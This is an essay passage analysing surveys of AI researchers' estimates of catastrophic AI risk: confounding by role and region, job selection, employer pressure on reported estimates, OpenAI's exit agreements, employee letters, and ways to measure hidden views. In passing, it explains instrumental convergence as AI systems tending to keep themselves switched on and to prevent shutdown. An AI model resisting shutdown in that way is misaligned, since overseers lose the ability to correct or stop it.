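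As a better test, Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If the higher payment brings in many more industry researchers and their mean estimate stays the same, the original sample was probably fairly representative.

A survey of frontier lab staff could apply the same idea on a small scale. Suppose a team randomly chose 30 people at a lab and 30 at universities, and paid enough to get 27 answers from each group. With an SD of 23 points, the survey could reliably detect only gaps of about 18 points or more, so it would probably miss a gap of 8. But it would be well protected against nonresponse bias. If the three people missing from a group would have given estimates 20 points lower than the others, the group's mean would be off by only 2 points. With a 15% response rate, the same difference would put the mean off by 17 points.

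## What differs between the groups besides their employer?

Even if everyone at every lab and university answered a survey, a gap between the groups' average estimates wouldn't show that the employer caused it. The staff of OpenAI and FHI did different jobs, and probably had different training and had read different things about AI risk. Statisticians call it confounding when something related to both where people work and what they believe makes the employer seem to have an effect it doesn't have, or hides a real one.

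### Comparing people in the same role

According to *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, Bensinger's 2021 survey asked about respondents' roles as well as their employers. People could tick one box if they were doing, or had done, "a lot of technical AI safety research", and another for governance research or strategy analysis about AGI. Five of OpenAI's six respondents ticked the technical box, compared with five of the 12 from universities. The 8-point gap in means is therefore between a mostly technical group and a more mixed one.

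The table separates the roles, using new calculations from the published answers to question 2.

| Group | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, everyone | 6 | 21% | 26% |
| Universities, everyone | 12 | 29% | 15% |
| OpenAI, technical safety | 5 | 20% | 30% |
| FHI and CHAI or Berkeley, technical safety | 5 | 37% | 40% |
| FHI, strategy or governance | 4 | 22% | 13.5% |
| FHI, neither box ticked | 3 | 25% | 15% |

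Counting only technical safety researchers doubles the gap in means from 8 points to 16, and moves OpenAI's median from 11 points above the universities' to 10 points below it. OpenAI's figures barely change because it loses only one respondent, while the universities lose seven, whose mean estimate is 23%. If the gap is real, the mix of roles made it look smaller.

The mix of roles can't explain why MIRI's estimates were so high. All five MIRI respondents had done a lot of technical safety research, and their mean estimate was 80%, compared with 29% for the ten technical researchers at OpenAI and the universities. That 51-point gap is almost the same as the 52-point gap between MIRI and everyone else who named an employer. But nobody from Open Philanthropy reported doing a lot of technical safety research, so the survey can't be used to compare MIRI with the other independent nonprofit among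 people in the same role.

Technical researchers weren't generally more worried than strategy researchers. Outside MIRI, the mean estimates were 29% for the ten technical researchers who named an employer and 28% for the seven strategy researchers. Technical researchers gave higher estimates within FHI, but Open Philanthropy's three strategy researchers had a higher mean (35%) than OpenAI's five technical researchers.

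### Why ten people can't settle which comparison is right

The 16-point gap comes from comparing people who do similar work, but with only five people in each group, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 23% of the time even if employer made no difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from OpenAI's mean being 45 points lower to 12 points higher, so it includes 16 points, 8 points and no gap.

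Changing just two of the unstable answers mentioned earlier would change the result. If the CHAI or Berkeley respondent who answered 63% had been in a better mood and said 33%, and the FHI respondent who answered 56% had read the question literally and said 38%, the gap would have been 7 points.

Bensinger also looked at technical researchers separately when he tested his prediction about question 1 in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*. By his measure, three of the five at universities and two of the five at OpenAI gave estimates above 10%.

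The tick-boxes are imprecise too. Respondents had to judge what counted as "a lot" of research. One person with an undisclosed affiliation, who answered 90% to question 2, wasn't sure and ticked neither box. The boxes also covered past work, so someone who had moved from technical research to management could still tick the first one.

A larger survey would reduce the effect of chance but would still leave open why people had those roles. At a lab, technical safety may be one of several jobs that an engineer could take without being especially worried. University researchers have more freedom to choose their topics, so those who choose technical safety may already be unusually worried. Comparing only technical researchers would then set a lab's fairly typical staff against a university's most worried ones and exaggerate the gap. If people instead end up in technical safety for similar reasons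 everywhere, comparing only technical researchers is fairer. Ten answers with no record of why anyone chose their work can't show which is true.

### Region and prior thought

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, estimates differed more by where respondents were educated and how much they had thought about the question than by type of employer. On the extinction question, Grace and colleagues found equal medians in industry and academia. The median was 10% for people educated in Asia and 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. It was 9% for people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% for those who had thought little about it.

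Because so many answers cluster at 5% and 10%, these medians may exaggerate how much the groups disagree. However, this clustering did not exaggerate the difference between industry and academia, though it could have.

The region where someone did their undergraduate degree is the easiest of these characteristics to interpret, because people nearly always finish that degree before they join an employer. Working at a lab can affect how much people think about AI risk, but not where they studied. If the mix of regions differs between sectors, it can therefore distort the employer gap, but the gap can't have caused the regional difference.

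Expectations about how soon AI will become powerful also differ by region. Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers educated in Asia expected AI that outperforms humans at every task significantly sooner than those educated in North America did. People who expect such AI sooner may also consider it more dangerous, although the Asian-educated group also gave higher median probabilities to good long-run outcomes.

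Differences in where researchers were educated could hide an employer gap. In an invented example, researchers educated in Asia give estimates 10 points higher than others, and industry researchers give estimates 4 points lower than academics educated in the same region.

| | Educated in Asia | Educated elsewhere | Share educated in Asia | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 18% | 8% | 60% | 14% |
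| Academia | 22% | 12% | 20% | 14% |

The overall means are equal, even though industry researchers are less worried in both regions. If the shares were reversed, the overall gap would be 8 points, twice the gap within each region. Comparing industry and academia within each region would avoid this problem, and the open-source code that AI Impacts released with a reanalysis of the 2023 survey might help outsiders do this.

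Differences in how much people had already thought about AI are harder to interpret. On the long-run question, those who had thought more about it gave the same median for an extremely bad outcome as those who had thought less (5%), but a higher median for an extremely good outcome (15% compared with 10%). The contradictory percentages mentioned earlier make this pattern uncertain. Thinking about AI may lead people to expect more extreme outcomes in both directions, or people who already expect extreme outcomes may find AI more interesting to think about.

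### Do people worry more once they know the arguments?

Field measured familiarity more directly than AI Impacts did. He asked his 111 respondents how well they knew four AI safety terms, on a scale from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, methods for checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than humans.

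People who knew AI safety terms better were more worried on several measures. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

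The relationship with overall concern was weaker. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in agreement. In the conclusion, Field describes low familiarity as "strongly correlated" with low concern, which overstates this result. If about 90 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.42 to −0.02.

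The respondents' jobs may also explain much of the correlation. Field's safety researchers, by far the most worried group, also knew the terms well. His averages imply a correlation of about −0.39 between being a safety researcher and agreeing that the risks are overstated. If being a safety researcher also had a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term "instrumental convergence", then knowing the term would have a correlation of about −0.2 with agreeing that the risks are overstated, even if familiarity made no difference within either group. It would be more informative to know whether academics outside AI safety worry more when they know the terms.

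Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, people would become more concerned as they study it. For example, someone who believes people can always switch off a misbehaving AI system may become less confident after learning why a system with almost any goal might try to prevent that. Staff at an organization who discuss such arguments every day would then give higher estimates than staff at one where the arguments rarely come up.

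Concern may instead lead to study. People who already find AI frightening have more reason to read about it, and people who find the idea silly are unlikely to learn its vocabulary. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their own results on prior thought. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was very worried before the event, but some of them had presumably already studied the arguments, so this doesn't show that the concern came first.

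An experiment can separate the two explanations, because random assignment prevents worried people from choosing to read more. Field ran a small one in which he randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts. These included an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not enough to rule out chance.

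This is some evidence that a brief introduction to the arguments doesn't change many experts' minds. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of study, since the texts took under five minutes to read. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text.

Training could also affect both familiarity and concern. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew slightly less than others about some technical machine learning concepts. Field also cites the researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing AI systems, and a philosophy approach, which uses thought experiments about much more advanced ones. A researcher trained in the engineering approach might know all the safety terms and still consider the arguments too speculative. If a lab hires more people like that than a safety institute does, the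 two groups' estimates could already differ when they are hired.

### Job choice and workplace influence

Researchers' views may differ by employer because people choose employers that fit their existing views, or because their colleagues and daily work change their views. Either can produce the same survey results.

In a hypothetical case, ten researchers put the risk at 5% and another ten put it at 25%. Ten of the twenty join a lab and the rest join a university. If they choose jobs that suit their views and nobody changes their mind afterwards, the lab might have eight of the less worried researchers and two of the more worried ones.

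The researchers might instead choose jobs by salary or city, so that the lab and the university each get five people who estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe and five who estimate 5%. Over the next three years, three of the lab's worried employees come to agree with their calmer colleagues and lower their estimates to 5%. At the university, three of the calmer employees raise theirs to 25%.

| | Lab mean on joining | University mean on joining | Lab mean three years later | University mean three years later |
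|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job choice | 9% | 21% | 9% | 21% |
| Workplace influence | 15% | 15% | 9% | 21% |

Under either explanation, a survey taken three years later would find the same 12-point gap in means and the same individual answers, with eight people at 5% and two at 25% in the lab, and the reverse at the university. Surveying more people wouldn't distinguish the explanations, because they differ only in what people believed when they joined.

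Job choice and the influence of colleagues probably both contributed to MIRI's high estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to apply to a nonprofit that studies it, and people who do join work with colleagues who consider the danger severe. It is harder to predict how job choice affects a lab's average, because some worried people may refuse to help build advanced AI while others may join a lab to make it safer.

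Whether researchers should adjust for a characteristic depends partly on whether staff had it before they joined or acquired it through their employer. Comparing MIRI's staff with people elsewhere who know as much about instrumental convergence would remove a source of confounding if the staff learned about it before they applied, but would remove part of the employer's real influence if they learned about it from colleagues at MIRI. The same applies to role, since an employer can move someone into safety work.

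Bensinger didn't ask when people had joined their employer or what they had believed at the time. A few comments suggest that some estimates were fairly old. One OpenAI respondent said their numbers had hardly moved in two years, and someone with an undisclosed affiliation wrote that their answer to question 2 was partly anchored on things they had said a year or two earlier. Neither comment shows whether an employer had shaped the original estimate.

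A future survey could ask how long people had worked for their employer. If workplaces change people's views, estimates from new employees at labs and universities should differ less than those from long-serving employees. But the same pattern would appear if nobody changed their mind and people who disagreed with their colleagues tended to leave. Surveying people when they join and again a few years later would better distinguish these explanations, as long as the second survey included those who had left.

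## Does employer pressure change what people report?

Lab staff might report lower estimates of AI risk than they believe, to protect their company or career, and nonprofit staff might report higher ones because their funding depends on AI being seen as dangerous. In the 2021 survey, such pressure could explain the whole gap in mean estimates between OpenAI and the universities, but not the much larger gap between OpenAI and MIRI.

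There is good evidence that some lab employees have been afraid to criticize their employers. Nobody appears to have measured whether that fear changes the estimates they give in an anonymous survey.

### Splitting a gap into its parts

The difference between two groups' average estimates is a sum:

Observed gap = difference in belief + difference in reporting bias + difference in who answers

The survey is meant to measure the difference in belief between employer groups, among everyone eligible to answer. Reporting bias is a systematic difference between what respondents believe and what they write down. Who answers can also affect the results, because they leave out people who ignored the survey and, for the 2021 comparisons, people who responded but left the employer field blank.

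In an invented example, researchers at a lab and a university both put the risk at 25% on average. The lab researchers who respond believe the risk is 23% on average, but each reports a number three points lower, so the lab's published mean is 20%. The university researchers who respond believe it is 28% on average and answer honestly. The published gap is 8 points, even though average belief is the same at both institutions. Underreporting at the lab accounts for 3 of those points, and differences in who responded account for the other 5.

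Employer pressure can affect survey results in more than one way, and a survey shows only the combined effect. A worried lab employee who is afraid of being recognized could report a lower estimate of catastrophe, leave the employer field blank, or ignore the survey. Each choice makes the lab's staff look less worried, but only lowering the estimate is reporting bias. Paying respondents more might persuade people who would have ignored the survey to answer it, without making anyone more candid.

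People also decline surveys for reasons unrelated to their employer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who already believed in existential risk. Refusals like his change the makeup of the sample, even if every respondent answers honestly.

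### How much would OpenAI's respondents have to hide?

The 2021 answers can't be used to tell whether anyone understated their estimate, but they can be used to calculate how large the understatement would have to be. The table assumes that everyone outside OpenAI answered honestly. Its figures are new calculations from the published answers, using the means for question 2.

| Group compared with OpenAI (mean 21%) | Group's mean | Understatement needed to remove the gap | OpenAI's true mean as a multiple of its reported mean |
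|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 59 points | 3.9 |
| Open Philanthropy | 35% | 15 points | 1.7 |
| Everyone else who named an employer, without MIRI | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Universities | 29% | 8 points | 1.4 |

An average understatement of 59 points is very hard to believe. If each of the six OpenAI respondents had hidden that much, the three who wrote 30% would have believed 89%, and the one who wrote 2% would have believed 61%. The respondent who wrote 2%, as mentioned earlier, took their low probabilities quite seriously. Someone hiding their real view could have left the comment box empty, but another respondent, who gave 15% and 30%, used it to explain at length how their answer to question 1 would change if the safety research continued while people were building the first AGI.

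Pressure on lab staff also can't explain why MIRI differed from everyone else. The 16 respondents from FHI, CHAI or Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy had no OpenAI shares to lose, yet their mean was 50 points below MIRI's. If OpenAI's staff had felt no pressure and answered like those 16, OpenAI's mean would have risen by only 10 points.

Underreporting could much more easily explain the gap between OpenAI and the universities. The means differ by about eight points, or a total of 49 points across OpenAI's six respondents, so one person who believed 79% but wrote 30% could account for the whole gap. If all six had reported half their real estimates, OpenAI's true mean would be 41%, well above the universities' 29% but about half of MIRI's.

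The medians complicate the explanation that pressure makes OpenAI's staff look calmer than university researchers, because by this measure they don't look calmer. OpenAI's median was 11 points above the universities', and if its staff understated their estimates, the typical OpenAI respondent was even more worried than the median indicates.

The same reasoning applies to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which industry and academic researchers had equal medians. If industry researchers understated their estimates, they may be more worried than academics even though the medians were equal. They probably had less reason to do so than the six from OpenAI, because the published results didn't identify their companies.

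### Which way does the pressure push?

The obvious pressure on lab staff is to report lower estimates. An employee who says publicly that their company's product has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe could upset managers, investors and colleagues. They may also own shares whose value depends on the company's success, and some may find it uncomfortable to believe that their work is dangerous. That discomfort could change what they believe as well as what they report, and an anonymous survey would only help them report their beliefs candidly.

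The 2021 survey did not fully protect respondents' anonymity. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* mentions that Bensinger removed respondents' names before he published the spreadsheet, so he had apparently seen at least some of them. Colleagues could also try to guess who wrote each response. Only six respondents were labeled as affiliated with OpenAI, and one of them mentioned having worked in the field for about six years. Anyone in the company chat channel where Barnes posted the survey might have been able to narrow down who that was.

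But labs can also benefit from talk of danger. Critics accuse them of advertising their products as powerful enough to threaten humanity, or of encouraging rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow. An employee who shares the company's interests might then report a higher estimate. The direction of the pressure could also vary between labs. An employee who puts the risk at 0.1% may hesitate to say so at a lab whose chief executive often warns about catastrophe.

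Nonprofit staff have a more straightforward reason to report high estimates. An organization that exists to reduce the danger from AI is harder to justify if the danger is tiny, and researchers who depend on AI safety grants have a similar interest. One commenter on the 2021 results acknowledged that high estimates made his past and future work on AI seem more important. He didn't think this had affected his judgment, but people are rarely good at detecting such effects in themselves.

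MIRI's respondents were at least as easy to identify as OpenAI's, because there were only five of them and a colleague collected their answers. Someone at MIRI who privately put the risk at 10% might not have wanted a coworker to see that number. Such reluctance could have raised MIRI's mean, although the pressure would have had to be enormous to account for most of a 50-point gap.

Bensinger himself suggested that his position at MIRI and the online argument before the survey might have influenced the answers. Psychologists use the term social desirability bias for people's tendency to give the answer they think will please whoever is asking. This bias would not affect the gaps between employers if it raised everyone's answers by the same amount, but it would if, for example, MIRI staff cared more about Bensinger's opinion than OpenAI staff did.

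### Why did 17 people leave their employer blank?

In 2021, a worried OpenAI employee could easily give their real estimate and leave the employer field blank. If several people did this, the six respondents labeled as OpenAI staff would be the less worried ones, and OpenAI's mean would be too low even though nobody had given a false number. The spreadsheet doesn't show who these people might be, but if they exist, the higher estimates of OpenAI's mean discussed earlier are more plausible than the lower ones.

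The answers from people who did not name an employer support this explanation only weakly. Their mean was 45%, compared with 37% for the 27 people who named one. The difference is 7 points before the means are rounded, and it could easily be due to chance. The groups are small and the answers vary widely, so the standard error of the difference is about 10 points.

People also leave optional fields blank for more ordinary reasons. Some skip any field that a form doesn't require. Those who had just left OpenAI may not have known what to write. MIRI staff might have left it blank because their employer was obvious to Bensinger. If most of the 17 had reasons like these, the blanks would be weak evidence that people feared their employers.

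### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest evidence of pressure on lab employees concerns what they could say after they left. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees had to agree not to criticize the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

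Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never used the provision and that he hadn't known about it. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he also said it should never have been in any document. Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his account. Business Insider reports that one of them, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. A California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

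In a Vox passage reposted on Hasnain's personal blog, OpenAI's chief strategy officer Jason Kwon acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019. It was already in place when Bensinger wrote to OpenAI's staff and to people who had recently left for his 2021 survey. Former employees could have had more to lose from speaking than current employees expected to lose, so we shouldn't assume that people are free to talk once they leave a lab.

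OpenAI changed its position within a week of the first report. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and told them it would not cancel their vested equity.

These agreements gave people a strong reason not to criticize OpenAI in public, but it is less clear that they affected survey answers. A 30% estimate of AI catastrophe isn't obviously criticism of OpenAI, since someone could believe that the company lowers the risk. Many employees may not have known about the provision before they resigned, and those who did could still have trusted Bensinger to keep their names private. The agreements therefore make reporting bias in 2021 more plausible, but they don't show how large any bias was.

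### Letters from lab employees

In June 2024, soon after the Vox reports, 13 current and former lab employees signed a letter asking for more freedom to discuss the dangers of AI, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves, and some feared retaliation. They also pointed out that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about weren't yet regulated.

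The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles: no agreements that forbid criticism about risk; an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization; a culture of open criticism; and no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had set up an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included Altman. A company hotline doesn't provide the independent route the signers wanted.

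We may learn more from who signed by name than from the text. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former ones gave their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab who signed by name. We would expect this pattern if current OpenAI staff felt less free to speak than former staff. The two anonymous former employees signed 12 days after the Bloomberg report, so they may have been worried about something other than the equity clause, such as their reputation or their chances of another job. Or they may not have received OpenAI's message.

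Still, the letter doesn't show how signers would answer an anonymous survey. It mentions possible human extinction but gives no probability. People who write such a letter are also probably more worried than their colleagues, or have had worse experiences.

Two years later, the companies themselves supported a far larger letter. "Pacing the Frontier", published on July 28, 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. It had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day. akrolsmir's copy of the public list from launch day, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), includes 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

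More than a thousand employees signed the letter, but those at Anthropic and OpenAI could do so without contradicting their leaders, and some may even have felt pressure to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Both companies endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

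The letter also asks for little that a moderately worried person would reject. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, calls its language careful and slightly vague, and notes that it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign it as a precaution, while someone who puts it at 80% could refuse because it doesn't go far enough.

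The comments that 70 signers added are better evidence of freedom to speak. Swante Scholz of Google worried that the company was contributing to a race that made existential risks much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build things smarter than humans without a known way to control them. Neither used a pseudonym. Others were much calmer. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.

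These comments show that at least some current employees can say alarming things under their own names. We don't know how many others wanted to and held back. About 24% of the signers at launch (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, even though many senior staff supported the letter. Some may have feared their managers, but others may have wanted to avoid journalists, online abuse or attention from future employers. The list includes anonymous signers' employers, so someone could check whether anonymity was more common at companies that hadn't endorsed the letter. But that would measure willingness to be named, not how far anyone's stated estimate differs from what they believe.

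A letter that employers hadn't endorsed would be a better test of independence. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed one about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that their companies were said to be negotiating for an arrangement with the US government that Anthropic had rejected, so the signers were resisting a deal their employers might have wanted. But employees may feel freer to object to a particular contract than to say that their company's central project could kill everyone.

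### What people say after they leave

Former employees often speak more bluntly than current ones. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. This could suggest that employees hide their fears until they resign.

Another explanation is that worried people are more likely to resign. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 employees put the risk at 70% and the other 90 put it at 10%. If five of the worried employees leave and nobody else does, every former employee will say 70%, while the remaining staff will average 13%. This gap would exist even if everyone had answered honestly.

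Jacob Coxon's case shows why statements made before and after a resignation are hard to compare unless they address the same question. The launch-day list compiled by akrolsmir names him as an Anthropic employee. When he resigned that September, he publicly discussed how well staff at Anthropic and OpenAI understood the stakes. His later statement is more pointed, but signing a cautious letter is so different from describing colleagues that we can't tell whether his beliefs had changed or only what he felt able to say.

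### Are public estimates lower than anonymous ones?

Bensinger argued that pressure made people's public estimates too low. In the comments under Carlsmith's report, he gave the example of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on socially useful careers. In 2017 it put the risk of a severe, possibly existential AI catastrophe within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Relying partly on private correspondence with researchers, Bensinger believed that most specialists would give a higher estimate, and he later tested this in his survey.

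After the survey, he suggested several reasons for the difference. Someone who calls a danger likely, rather than unlikely but worth preparing for, sounds like a crank instead of a sober scientist. He thought similar social forces had led scientists and institutions to understate the risk of COVID-19 in early 2020. Worried researchers might also fear causing a panic, encouraging countries to race each other, or provoking badly designed laws. People with unusual opinions are also asked to justify them more often, and not everyone has time to do so.

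A university researcher could have all of these reasons too, so a low public estimate from a lab employee isn't necessarily the result of working at a lab.

People can also lower their public estimates without saying anything false. Bensinger objected to writers who gave only the lowest probability they needed for their argument. Nanda's "at least 10%" and Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" also give only a lower bound, so either man might believe 11% or 60%. If we record both as 10%, public estimates from labs will look lower than the beliefs behind them.

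One commenter on Bensinger's results recalled two conversations with people who might be put off by high numbers. In both, the commenter gave unusually low probabilities that very powerful AI would arrive soon, and only realized it afterwards. The same commenter felt uneasy during the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, because they were giving 65% to things they expected respected colleagues to put at 10%, but they wrote down their real numbers anyway.

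But comparing surveys doesn't clearly support Bensinger. If anonymity lets people give higher estimates, anonymous surveys should generally produce higher numbers than public statements. His own survey did, but the reader who had compared it with earlier estimates pointed out that three earlier anonymous surveys had produced notably lower averages: one at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, the first AI Impacts survey and the 2020 survey. The reader thought it was too convenient to keep the theory and attribute the exceptions to chance.

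The commenter who had taken the 2020 survey thought it was the only strong evidence against the theory among the surveys, because the 2008 survey was too old and the AI Impacts respondents came from a different field with different habits of reasoning. That seems reasonable. The 2020 survey reached many of the same organizations and still had a much lower median, which is a serious problem for the theory.

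The same commenter suggested how the theory might still hold. People who feel less expert may copy what they take to be the expert consensus, which they learn from public statements. If the estimates in those statements are too low, anonymous answers will be too low as well, even when they are sincere. This could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because both high and low anonymous averages would be consistent with public pressure.

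More recent public statements don't show whether employer pressure changes what people report either. Geoffrey Irving's public estimate of about one half was higher than any anonymous answer from OpenAI in 2021. But he gave it five years later, was estimating the chance of extinction rather than of a drastic loss of value, and was hand-picked by Palisade to be interviewed.

### Three ways to measure reporting bias

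No published survey of AI risk estimates appears to have used any of the following tests. AI Impacts' experiments with different payments, logos and question wordings come closest, but they show how the survey's design affects participation and answers, not whether people hide their views from an employer.

The simplest test is to tell a randomly chosen half of the lab staff that their estimates will be anonymous, and the other half that their names will appear beside their estimates. Because the split is random, both halves should hold similar beliefs. If the anonymous half averages 30% and the named half 22%, being named lowers reported estimates by about 8 percentage points.

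Detecting an 8-point effect of naming on lab employees would take about 130 of them in each half, as in the earlier calculation for an 8-point gap. Showing that naming affects lab staff 8 points more than academics would take about 260 people in each of four groups, or 1,040 in total, because both of the differences being compared are uncertain.

The named version would probably also cause more people to quit the survey, and those who quit may be the most worried. The researchers should therefore assign the versions only after people agree to take part, and count how many quit each one. They would also have to convince lab staff that the anonymous version was anonymous. If staff doubted this, both groups would understate their estimates and the researchers would wrongly find no bias.

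A list experiment protects respondents better because they never reveal their answer to the sensitive question, even to the researchers. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this month", and reports only how many are true. Another group sees the same four plus "I think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe". If the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.3, about 50% of people agree with the extra one.

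This privacy makes the result very imprecise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each group has 200 people, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 0.20

The true share in the example could therefore be from about 30% to 70%. If 40% of lab staff agreed with the statement when asked directly, the experiment couldn't show whether the others were hiding anything. Comparing labs with universities would need 800 people and would still have a margin of error of about 28 points. Reducing the margin for one employer group to 5 points would take more than 6,000 people, over twice as many as answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

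Researchers can get a more precise result from the same respondents by using two lists. One group sees the sensitive statement on the first list and the other group sees it on the second, so each list produces an estimate from all respondents. If answers to the two lists are unrelated, averaging the two estimates reduces the 20-point margin of error to about 14 points. The harmless statements also need careful selection, because anyone who reports that all five statements are true reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. The method measures only the share of people who put the risk above 10%, so it would not detect understatement by someone who believes 80% but admits to 20%.

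The third test is to ask the same people for their estimates before and after they leave a lab. This removes the differences between individuals that make small samples noisy. If changes in a person's estimate had a standard deviation of 15 points, 55 leavers and 55 colleagues who stayed would be enough to detect an 8-point difference between the two groups' average changes. The comparison with colleagues is necessary because news about AI could change everyone's estimate in the meantime.

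Even then, a rise in leavers' estimates wouldn't prove they had been hiding their views. They may have become more worried and left for that reason, or changed their minds at a new job. Asking them afterwards whether their first answer was honest would help, although people often misremember what they used to believe. The second survey should also include a question about exit agreements, since a former employee with equity at stake may be less candid than before.

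Bensinger sent his 2021 survey to people who had recently left OpenAI as well as to current staff. But the published results don't show which respondents had left, and nobody answered twice. If he still has the names he removed, he could ask the same 44 people the same two questions again. Some have probably changed employers since then, and moves into labs would be as useful for comparison as moves out. Carlsmith, for example, published his 5% estimate while working for Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.
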